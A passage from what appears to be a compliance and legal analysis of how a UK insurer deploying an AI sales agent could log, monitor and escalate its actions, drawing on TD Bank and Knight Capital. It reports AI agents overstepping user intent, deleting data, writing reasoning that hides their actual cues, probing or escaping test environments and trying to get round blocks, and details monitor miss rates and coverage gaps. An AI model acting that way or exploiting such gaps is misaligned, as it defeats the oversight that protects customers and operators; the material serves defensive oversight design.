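Ferguson insisted at a conference that "audit trails tell the real story", but Brinsa stresses that no rule, statute or court ruling stands behind his remarks, so their legal weight is easy to overstate. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan says Ferguson's insistence on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

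The remarks are a better guide to what the FTC's investigators may ask for. Five days later, a senior official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Milwaukee Sun, *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*). The FTC enforces US consumer law and has no role in a UK fraud prosecution, but a UK prosecutor would have good reason to ask for the same records.

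### Recording what the supervisors did

Section 199 requires a human wrongdoer, so a log of the agent's conduct is not enough to prove the case. The agent's messages would prove that customers received false statements, but not that the sales manager knew about them. To prove the manager knew, a prosecutor would look at which complaints the manager opened, which alerts the manager closed and which settings the manager changed. The insurer would need the same records to show that it had supervised the manager.

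Records of supervision can support the defence in ways that policies alone do not. Skansen had policies but could not show that its staff had read them. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers handles 190 approval requests in a day, and the log shows that each stayed open for four seconds. The reviewer spent less than 13 minutes on all of them and cannot have read them properly. At two minutes each, the total would be more than six hours, which is at least consistent with careful reading. The reviewer might still have been looking at something else, so a history of corrections and refusals would be stronger evidence.

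For each alert, the log needs to record the reason for the decision as well as the outcome. An entry that read only "alert closed" would not help a court decide whether it was reasonable to let an evaluation continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did. A note of what the staff knew and why they did not stop the test would help, and one written at the time is more convincing than an explanation given after the damage.

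### The agent's own explanation

The insurer should keep any reasoning the agent writes before it acts, but this text doesn't reliably show why the agent acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, but the Singapore working group's warning about such text dates from 2026.

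An explanation that an agent writes after the event deserves even less trust. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but this could not establish what had caused the deletion. Written reasoning can show an investigator where to look, but the tool calls and messages are better evidence of what happened.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if the people whose conduct it records can edit it. One common protection uses hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one.

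In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents from outside the computer they run on, gives each entry a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and a hash of its own. The software calculates the new hash from the sequence number, the previous hash and the entry's contents. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, which are much shorter than real ones.

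| No. | Event on 3 March | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12: a monitor flags a statement about flood cover | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:40: the sales manager closes the alert with "no action" | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 09:41: the agent makes the same statement to another customer | 7c09 | e2d6 |

Suppose that customers complain six months later, and the sales manager changes entry 2 to read "referred to compliance".

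1. The checking software recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 19b3. The log still contains 7c09, so the software reports a mismatch.
2. The manager replaces 7c09 with 19b3 in entry 2. Entry 3 still contains 7c09 as the previous hash, so the software now finds a mismatch there.
3. The manager recalculates entry 3 and every later entry. The chain is now consistent, but entry 3's own hash is no longer e2d6.
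4. On the evening of 3 March, the insurer had sent e2d6 to its auditor. The auditor compares the two hashes and discovers that someone has rewritten the log.

If the manager deleted entry 2, the sequence numbers would jump from 1 to 3. Without the outside copy in the last step, someone with full control of the log could rewrite all of it without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when an organisation runs a log entirely by itself, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

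### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain protects entries only after the software has made them. If the software omits an event or records it falsely, the chain will still pass every check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs kept by an agent's own operating software. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

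The paper also points out that one authentic record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, is enough to disprove a deployer's claim that the agent stayed within its limits. Supporting the claim is harder, because the deployer needs independent records that would have revealed any violation. This is a strict logical test, and a court could accept less because the procedures defence requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. But an insurer whose only evidence was the agent's own log would be asking the court to assume that the log was complete.

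The example insurer could test that assumption by comparing the log with records the agent cannot alter, such as those held by the insurer's email server and its bank. If the email server had sent 50,000 of the agent's messages in a month and the log listed 49,940, the insurer would have to explain the 60 missing messages.

A hash chain also does not establish that the person logged in as the reviewer was the reviewer, or that they read what they approved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* leaves identity and authorisation to separate controls. The paper acknowledges that its evidence system does not prevent misconduct, which is an important limit when the offence is a failure to prevent.

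A UK court is unlikely to insist on a hash chain, because the technical standards are still unsettled. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft internet standard for agent logs that includes hash chains and makes digital signatures optional. Storage that the sales department cannot edit, with copies held elsewhere, might well be enough. More importantly, nobody whose conduct the log records should control it.

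### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. Article 26 requires deployers to keep any of these logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the other high-risk systems, and attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Even after these dates, the duties would probably not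 apply to the example insurer's sales agent, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not selling home insurance.

SEC Rule 17a-4 already sets longer periods for American broker-dealers, who must keep business communications for three years and their main financial records for six. They must keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that lets them recreate the original of any altered record.

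The fraud offence in English criminal law, by contrast, sets no period for which organisations must keep their logs, and prosecutors face no general time limit for serious offences, including this one. A firm might have to wait years for a trial, as in the Skansen case, which was tried more than four years after the 2013 contracts.

| Rule | Minimum period | Would records from 2013 have lasted until the trial? |
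|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Six months | No |
| SEC, broker-dealers' communications | Three years | No |
| SEC, broker-dealers' main financial records | Six years | Yes |
| UK fraud offence | None | Only if the firm chose to keep them |

These are minimum periods, and a firm that suspects wrongdoing should suspend deletion at once. Skansen's new chief executive began investigating in early 2014, when even a firm with a fairly short retention period could still have saved many of the records. Short retention is most dangerous when fraud goes unnoticed for years.

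Six years would be a sensible starting point for how long the example insurer keeps the agent's conversations about cover. That is the usual time limit for contract claims in England, so the insurer may also need these records for disputes with customers. It could keep risk assessments, changes to settings and decisions about alerts for longer, because they take up little space. The insurer should also get its own copy of any logs the vendor holds, because the vendor may delete them sooner or go out of business.

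### Why firms hesitate to keep so much

A firm's lawyers may object that detailed logs, like stored prompts, supply evidence against it. The concern is rational, because without the logs the prosecution might be unable to prove the base fraud, and the insurer would then never need its defence.

But the insurer cannot count on the evidence disappearing. Customers keep emails, employees can testify and the vendor may hold its own copies. If the prosecution can prove the fraud from these, the insurer has destroyed only the material it needed to defend itself. Complete logs can also clear an honest manager, for example by showing that a complaint never reached them. Under an offence like the one Slabe proposes, missing logs would protect a deployer much less, because the prosecution would have to prove harm rather than a person's dishonesty.

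A firm may choose a schedule for deleting logs in advance, but it risks committing an offence if it starts deleting them once it suspects a fraud investigation is likely. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1987, anyone who knows or suspects that the police or the Serious Fraud Office are likely to investigate a serious fraud commits an offence by destroying documents they know or suspect are relevant, unless they prove they did not intend to conceal the facts.

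Privacy is a more difficult objection. The sales agent's conversations will contain customers' addresses and perhaps details of their health or debts, and the approval records will show much of what reviewers do all day. Under UK data protection law, organisations must not keep personal data longer than they need it. They can refuse a request to erase data they need for legal claims, but this does not justify keeping everything.

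*aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem. Its log encrypts the contents of each entry and calculates the chain from a hash of those contents. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the entry and records the deletion in the chain. The chain still passes its checks, and the organisation can prove that a reviewer approved a message at 09:40.

The insurer can no longer prove what the message said, though, and in a fraud case the wording could be crucial. It should therefore decide how long to keep each part of a message by its likely value as evidence. It could remove bank details and medical information after a few weeks but keep every statement about cover for six years. It should also tell its reviewers what it records about them and limit who can see those records.

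The last concern is volume. At 200,000 actions a month, the insurer would accumulate 14.4 million entries in six years, too many for anyone to read. Storing them would still be cheap. If each entry took up 20 kilobytes, the whole log would be 288 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

An investigator can reconstruct a particular sale without reading all the logs, by searching for the customer and following the reference number through the related entries. Finding false statements that no customer has complained about requires sampling and automated monitoring. If the insurer did neither, a prosecutor could point out that it had stored proof of 240 false statements a year without looking for any of them.

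## Monitoring by human approval, sampling and automated review

A deployer that keeps complete logs still has to decide who reads them and when. A person can approve each risky action before the agent takes it, people can read a random sample of actions afterwards, or an automated monitor, usually another AI model, can read everything and pass on what it flags. The Home Office expects firms to monitor their controls but has not said which method suits an AI agent, so a court would have to consider how well each one works and what it costs.

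Suppose the example insurer does not limit its sales agent's wording, so 20 of the agent's 200,000 monthly actions are false statements about cover, each costing a customer £2,000. A trained person takes five minutes to check one action against the policy and costs the insurer £30 an hour.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

The main advantage of human approval is that a reviewer who spots a false statement about flood cover can stop it before the customer sees it. The log also records who made the decision. A person may also notice things that software would not, such as a customer who has plainly misunderstood the question.

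Having people approve all 200,000 of the agent's actions would take about 16,700 hours a month, the work of more than 100 full-time staff, and would cost £500,000 to prevent losses of £40,000. No one could sensibly read "reasonable procedures" as requiring this. Human approval is realistic only for selected actions, and only if people read what they approve.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a figure of 97%.

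A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By the company's count, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

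Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

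Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding a human approver would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6%).

There are reasons to discount these results. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for replacing human approval with its automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if something went wrong. They were also trying to get coding work done, whereas an insurer could employ people whose only job is to review. On the other hand, the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and a false statement about flood cover may be harder to catch because it can look exactly like a true one.

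Anthropic's data from real use also support the automated check over manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

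The experiment does not settle why people approve dangerous requests. They may be tired, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes because it is usually right. The decline during a session suggests that fatigue matters, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Giving an insurer's reviewers more breaks would probably not be enough on its own.

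Changing what people have to approve looks more promising. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they at least show that people are reading the plans. Wording approved in advance has the same advantage, because a specialist can spend an hour on one paragraph that the agent then uses in thousands of conversations.

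If agents needed approval only for irreversible actions, as IMDA suggests, many would rarely have to ask. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic study, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. A sales agent would need approval more often, because emails to customers count as irreversible.

The approval step proposed earlier for the insurer, covering 2% of the agent's actions, would produce about 190 requests every working day. A single reviewer would pass 50 requests during the morning. Four reviewers would each handle just under 50 a day, although nobody knows whether the decline Anthropic measured in coders would appear at the same point in insurance staff.

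These figures have been public since August 2026. If an insurer relied only on one tired reviewer, a prosecutor could reasonably ask why it expected that reviewer to catch problems.

### What a random sample can and cannot show

Sampling costs much less than approving everything and interrupts nobody. It cannot stop a false statement, but it can lead to a correction. Customers normally have 14 days to cancel a new home insurance policy, so a weekly sample could find some errors before that period ends, while a monthly sample would often be too late.

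Sampling rarely finds rare events. If the insurer reads a random 1% of the agent's actions, it has a 99% chance of missing each false statement. The chance of missing all 20 in a given month is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the insurer has only about an 18% chance of finding any. Reading the 2,000 sampled actions takes 167 hours a month and finds, on average, one false statement every five months.

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 2,000 actions, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 300 bad actions in a month of 200,000.

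The rule comes from asking what error rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3. So a compliance report that read "we checked 2,000 conversations and found no false statements" would be consistent with an agent that made no false statements, 20, or nearly 300.

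To show that the agent made no more than about 20 false statements a month, the insurer would need a clean sample, with no false statements, of roughly 30,000 actions, which would take 2,500 hours to read. It should expect about three false statements in a sample that size, so it would probably not get a clean one.

Random sampling is much better at detecting a sudden deterioration. If a model update raised the agent's error rate tenfold, to 200 false statements a month, the same 1% sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of how common an error is. Complaints and flagged actions cannot, because both depend on someone or something noticing the error.

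The insurer could improve its chances by sampling the kinds of action where it expects false statements. Suppose only 10,000 of the agent's actions describe exclusions or limits on cover, and all 20 false statements are among them. If the reviewers took their 2,000 from this group, they would read a fifth of it and have almost a 99% chance of finding at least one false statement. They would find four on average, in the same 167 hours. This works only if the insurer has identified the right group, so it should also keep reading a few hundred actions from outside it.

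### What an automated monitor catches and misses

An automated monitor can read every action, so its performance depends on how well it judges them. This is measured by recall, the share of bad actions that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags.

Suppose the insurer's monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 18 of the 20 false statements and about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless actions. The reviewers therefore need 168 hours a month to read about 2,018 flagged actions. The random sample took almost exactly as long to review, but it contained an average of only 0.2 false statements. The reviewers' work costs about £5,000 a month, and the 18 statements would otherwise cost customers £36,000.

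Reviewers' workload depends mainly on the false-positive rate because harmless actions are far more common than bad ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged actions is bad, so the monitor would seem nearly useless to the person reading its output, even though its error rate would seem very low to an engineer.

Developers have published some real error rates. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code reviews riskier actions in two stages before they happen. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the action again, reasoning at length. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision.

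Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's work, and the miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user intended. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The table below applies these rates to the insurer's agent.

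| Monitor | Flagged actions a month | Hours of human review | False statements missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative monitor (90% recall, 1% false positives) | 2,018 | 168 | 2 |
| Anthropic's rates, first stage only | About 17,000 | About 1,420 | About 1 |
| Anthropic's rates, both stages | About 820 | About 68 | About 3 |

Switching from both stages to the first stage alone would catch about two more false statements a month and take about 1,350 more hours. At £30 an hour, the insurer would spend around £40,000 to prevent £4,000 in losses. It could reasonably refuse to switch, provided it had done this calculation and kept a record of it. If a missed action could cost £1 million, the same calculation would justify using the first stage alone.

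The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Recall also depends heavily on how difficult the cases are, so a single recall figure from a vendor omits most of what a deployer needs to know. In *Auto mode is now the default*, Anthropic reports a miss rate of 7% on attacks constructed by an outside research group, while Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which the check missed 81% of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases.

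In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

This problem would come up constantly with an insurance monitor. Whether "your policy covers flooding" is true depends on the customer's policy, so the monitor needs to read that policy as well as the message. Error rates measured on computer commands may therefore be a poor guide to error rates on insurance messages, which the insurer would have to measure itself.

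The insurer's 20 false statements may also not be independent of one another. If they all come from one misunderstanding about flood exclusions, a monitor prone to the same error could miss all 20 every month, even though a recall of 90% suggests it would catch 18. Using a different model for the monitor might help. So would sampling unflagged messages by subject, which gives the insurer a chance of finding a fault that the monitor cannot detect.

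Oversight depends just as much on how reviewers handle the flagged actions. If they recognised only 13.6% of the false statements they were shown, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would find two or three of the 18. Specialist reviewers who know that a monitor has raised a concern should do much better. But they would also learn that more than 99% of the flags are false alarms, and that kind of experience teaches people to click "approve". The insurer should record how many false statements its reviewers confirm, because a monitor's recall doesn't measure that.

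False alarms are less disruptive if the software can handle some of them itself. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after repeated blocks. The insurer's agent could likewise replace a flagged explanation with the approved wording. The customer would get a duller answer without a delay, and the reviewers could read the original message later.

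### How much of their own agents' work developers monitor

Calculations like these assume that the monitor reads everything. Even companies that build the most advanced models have not always managed this.

OpenAI has gone furthest in its public product. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company monitors all external use in which the model can use tools, and that this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for its internal agents. Probes read the model's internal activity, an AI model reviews the agent's work, further automated systems investigate, and people respond to what remains.

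Anthropic's coverage has been less even. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company monitored some kinds of traffic in full but only 0.02% of the traffic outside its named categories, and did so inconsistently. A second automated stage removed false positives and left about 50 cases a week for specialists to read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of the company's most advanced agents.

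If the example insurer monitored 0.02% of its agent's actions, it would look at 40 a month and have about a 0.4% chance of seeing any of the 20 false statements. That doesn't make Anthropic's choice unreasonable, because the company handles far more traffic and much of it may be low-risk. But a deployer should ask its vendor what share of the deployer's agent's traffic the vendor monitors, and what it looks for. A developer looking for signs that its model is pursuing the wrong goals has no particular reason to check whether a home insurance policy covers floods.

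The figure of 50 cases a week also doesn't show how long each case waited before somebody read it, which a court would want to know. Review after the event can still limit the damage if it happens within hours. The insurer's agent takes an average of more than 270 actions an hour, day and night, so a fault that appeared on Friday evening could affect around 17,000 actions before anyone arrived on Monday morning. An insurer that measured only its monitor's accuracy would not notice this delay, so it should also record the time from the action to the flag, and from the flag to a human decision.

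Gaps in coverage can be hard to see from inside an organisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's safety filters did not run on any traffic from the outside platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging.

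Those filters screened for dangerous requests from people, not misconduct by agents, but a deployer could easily have the same problem. A dashboard with no alerts could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitor is not running. The example insurer should compare the number of actions its monitor has read with the number its agent has taken. If the agent took 200,000 actions and the monitor read 150,000, a perfect recall figure would apply to only three-quarters of its actions.

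### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea is the clearest example of prosecutors treating poor monitoring coverage as a reason to punish a company. US law requires banks to have anti-money-laundering programmes, and large banks use software to flag suspicious transactions for staff to investigate.

The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes how little TD Bank's monitoring software covered. The bank excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the US system for payments such as wages and bills), most cheque activity and many other types of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped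 one of them. TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion, improve its programme and accept supervision by an independent monitor.

By value, the laundered money equaled less than 0.004% of what the bank had left unmonitored. The prosecutors were more interested in why the monitoring gap existed than in this proportion, which a bank could describe as a success rate above 99.99%, much like the example insurer's.

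IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the official announcement, describes the exclusions as intentional and says the monitoring programme stayed "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022, despite known deficiencies, emerging risks and new products. The bank postponed and cancelled projects to improve the programme because managers wanted to keep costs flat and avoid inconveniencing customers. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) that the authorities also criticised the bank for failing to meaningfully monitor transactions involving high-risk countries. So the bank had not simply concentrated its limited resources on the most dangerous transactions.

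This case is a limited guide to UK law. It ended in a negotiated plea, so no court ruled on how much monitoring would have been enough. Slabe points out that Congress has made it a federal crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. Section 199, by contrast, does not punish poor monitoring in itself. An insurer with a new AI agent also lacks the decades of experience and official guidance that banks have on what suspicious transactions look like.

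The reasoning still applies fairly well. Suppose the example insurer monitored its agent's web chats but left out emails and phone calls because adding them would cost too much. If a manager then used the agent to mislead customers by email, the insurer would have to defend that exclusion. Its defence would be much stronger if it had assessed the risk of each channel, monitored the riskiest first and set a date for adding the others. If its staff had warned about the emails for years and its managers had kept cancelling the project to monitor them, it would be in the same position as TD Bank.

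Cost is also a weaker excuse for failing to monitor software than for failing to monitor people. Anthropic describes its check as using a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), and no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for them. Monitoring a very large system can still be expensive, as OpenAI's experience shows. But for a firm with 200,000 actions a month, the main expense is likely to be paying people to read what the monitor flags. An insurer that wanted to save money could have the monitor check every action but set a higher threshold for flagging low-risk ones, which would be easier to defend than not checking those at all.

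### Which mix is defensible at which stakes

No court or regulator has approved a particular combination of these methods for AI agents, so any recommendation is an inference from the error rates, the costs and cases like TD Bank's. A sensible starting point is DeBardeleben's argument that approval and monitoring should depend on the possible harm, the uncertainty about the action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. For example, an institution can see a wrong refund in its accounts, but it may not discover a false statement about flood cover until the customer's house floods.

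The table applies these factors to the example insurer, using the limits on its agent set out earlier.

| Stakes | Examples | Mix that seems defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Low: small losses that the insurer would notice and could reverse | Standard quotes, policy documents, refunds up to £50 | Automatic checks on every action and a small random sample each week, with no individual approval |
| Medium: modest losses that add up or stay hidden | Explanations of cover in approved wording | A monitor that reads every message and holds those it flags, human review of the flags, and a targeted sample of unflagged messages |
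| High: serious losses, many customers affected, or an action nobody can undo | Explanations of cover in the agent's own words, messages to more than 100 customers | A monitor that reads the action first, then approval by a trained reviewer outside the sales department, with few enough requests to read properly |

For low-stakes actions, the sample is mainly for detecting whether the agent has suddenly got worse. It would be weak evidence that errors were rare, and the insurer should not use it to claim that they are. The automatic checks can be simple, such as comparing each quote with the pricing system.

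The monitor is most valuable in the medium category. On the illustrative figures, it would let the insurer find most of the false statements for about £5,000 a month, even if every action fell into this category. An insurer that could prevent £36,000 of losses for that price would struggle to explain why it had instead relied on a random sample that took as many staff hours. The targeted sample is there in case the monitor shares the agent's mistakes.

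Human approval still makes sense for high-stakes actions, even though people performed badly in Anthropic's experiment. The testers faced a stream of routine requests, which is the condition the insurer should avoid. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says its check does not replace careful human review there. A monitor that misses 17% of bad actions may be good enough for a refund, but not for a message that tells 50,000 customers they have flood cover. A specialist who approves two or three such messages a week has time to check each one against the policy.

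Explanations in the agent's own words are the hardest to assign to a type of review, because they can do serious harm but there are too many for a specialist to study each one at length. At five minutes each, reviewing 4,000 requests a month would take 333 hours, or just over two full-time staff. If the insurer could not pay for that, expanding the approved wording would be safer than letting reviewers skim.

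Changes to the agent's goals, permissions and wording are also high-stakes, because a dishonest manager could use them to mislead customers. Having a person review every change takes little time. If staff made 30 changes a month, someone outside the sales department could read them all in two and a half hours.

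## Escalating from an alert to a stop, an investigation and a report

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A deployer has to decide in advance which alerts stop the agent, who may stop it, how soon a person must review an alert, and whom to tell. The Home Office expects firms to investigate suspected fraud but sets no deadlines for responding to an AI agent's errors, so the deadlines suggested here for the example insurer are inferences.

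### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software, conventional code rather than an AI agent, made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine update.

In the days before, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market long after it had traded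 enough shares. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about 4 million trades.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

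The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no second check on new code. The SEC also found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to serious incidents, and said it needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect". Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

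The rule required controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading, which sounds much like the UK defence. But it applied directly to the firm's systems, so the SEC did not have to show that an employee was dishonest, and it specifically required brokers to block erroneous orders. No UK rule is as precise about an insurer's sales agent. The finding that carries over best is that senior people knew within minutes that something was wrong but had no instruction to disconnect the system first and diagnose it afterwards.

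### What a day's delay costs

Suppose an update to the example insurer's agent raises its rate of false statements from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The agent now makes 2,000 false statements a month, or about 67 a day, and each costs a customer £2,000.

| Time until the insurer stops the fault | False statements | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 3 | About £6,000 |
| One day | About 67 | About £133,000 |
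| A weekend (63 hours) | About 175 | About £350,000 |
| 60 days | About 4,000 | About £8 million |

A fault this large would be easy to see. The illustrative monitor would flag about 3,800 actions a month instead of about 2,000. More importantly, nearly half of the flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 before the update. A reviewer who read only ten flagged actions would almost certainly find a false statement. The size of the loss would therefore depend much more on how soon someone reviewed the flagged actions than on the monitor's accuracy.

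At nearly three false statements an hour, a two-hour limit for reading flags about insurance cover would be reasonable during the day. At night the insurer could pay a reviewer or restrict the agent to approved wording until morning. The insurer should set limits its staff can meet, because a prosecutor would compare the written limits with the times in its logs.

### Which alerts stop the agent, and who decides

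Some alerts should stop the agent without waiting for a person to respond. After its own security incidents in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer could do the same when an agent tries to open medical records or change its instructions. It should also do so when an agent tries to get round a block, since an agent that has found one way past a control may find another.

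A single flag about flood cover is nearly always a false alarm, so the insurer could wait until reviewers confirm three false statements on a subject within 24 hours before suspending the agent's answers on it. At the normal error rate, the monitor catches about 18 false statements a month. Three would fall on the same day by chance only about once every six weeks, and three on the same subject less often. After the faulty update, the monitor would catch about 60 a day. If reviewers kept up with the flags and most of the errors concerned flood cover, they would confirm a third false statement about it in little more than an hour.

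Stopping the agent from handling one subject, such as cover, costs little, because it can still give quotes while people answer questions about cover. Pausing the whole agent costs more. If a pause lost the insurer £1,000 an hour in sales, and a real fault would cost customers about £5,600 an hour, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 18%. The insurer would rarely know that chance precisely, but the calculation shows why staff should not wait until they are certain.

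Many staff besides the accountable manager should be able to stop the agent. A reviewer or complaints handler who sees the third false statement should be able to suspend the subject without permission, and should face no penalty for a false alarm. Restarting should be harder, and the sales department should not control it. If nervous staff stop the agent too often, the insurer can adjust the threshold using its records of past stops. Excessive stops are much easier to correct than 60 days of misleading customers.

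### Why an ignored alert can be worse than none

A firm that received no warning can argue that it could not have known about the fault. Knight could not argue this because a warning sign had been available in its 97 emails, which the SEC described as a potential opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened.

In a section 199 case, if the sales manager opened an alert and left the agent running, the alert would help to prove the knowledge that the base fraud requires. An ignored alert would also weaken the insurer's procedures defence, because its own system had detected the problem and its staff had done nothing. No court has considered an ignored alert from an AI monitor, but in Delaware's *Caremark* cases, courts likewise treat directors more harshly when they knowingly disregard a clear red flag.

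However, an alert that the manager never opened is weak evidence of what the manager knew, although it still counts against the insurer's procedures. When more than 99% of flags are false alarms, wrongly closing one looks like an ordinary mistake, but closing 50 about the same policy in a week does not.

TD Bank's guilty plea suggests that switching alerts off does not make a firm safer either. A better response is to limit alerts to the number staff can read. Knight's system sent the same message 97 times to people who had no reason to think it was urgent.

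### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

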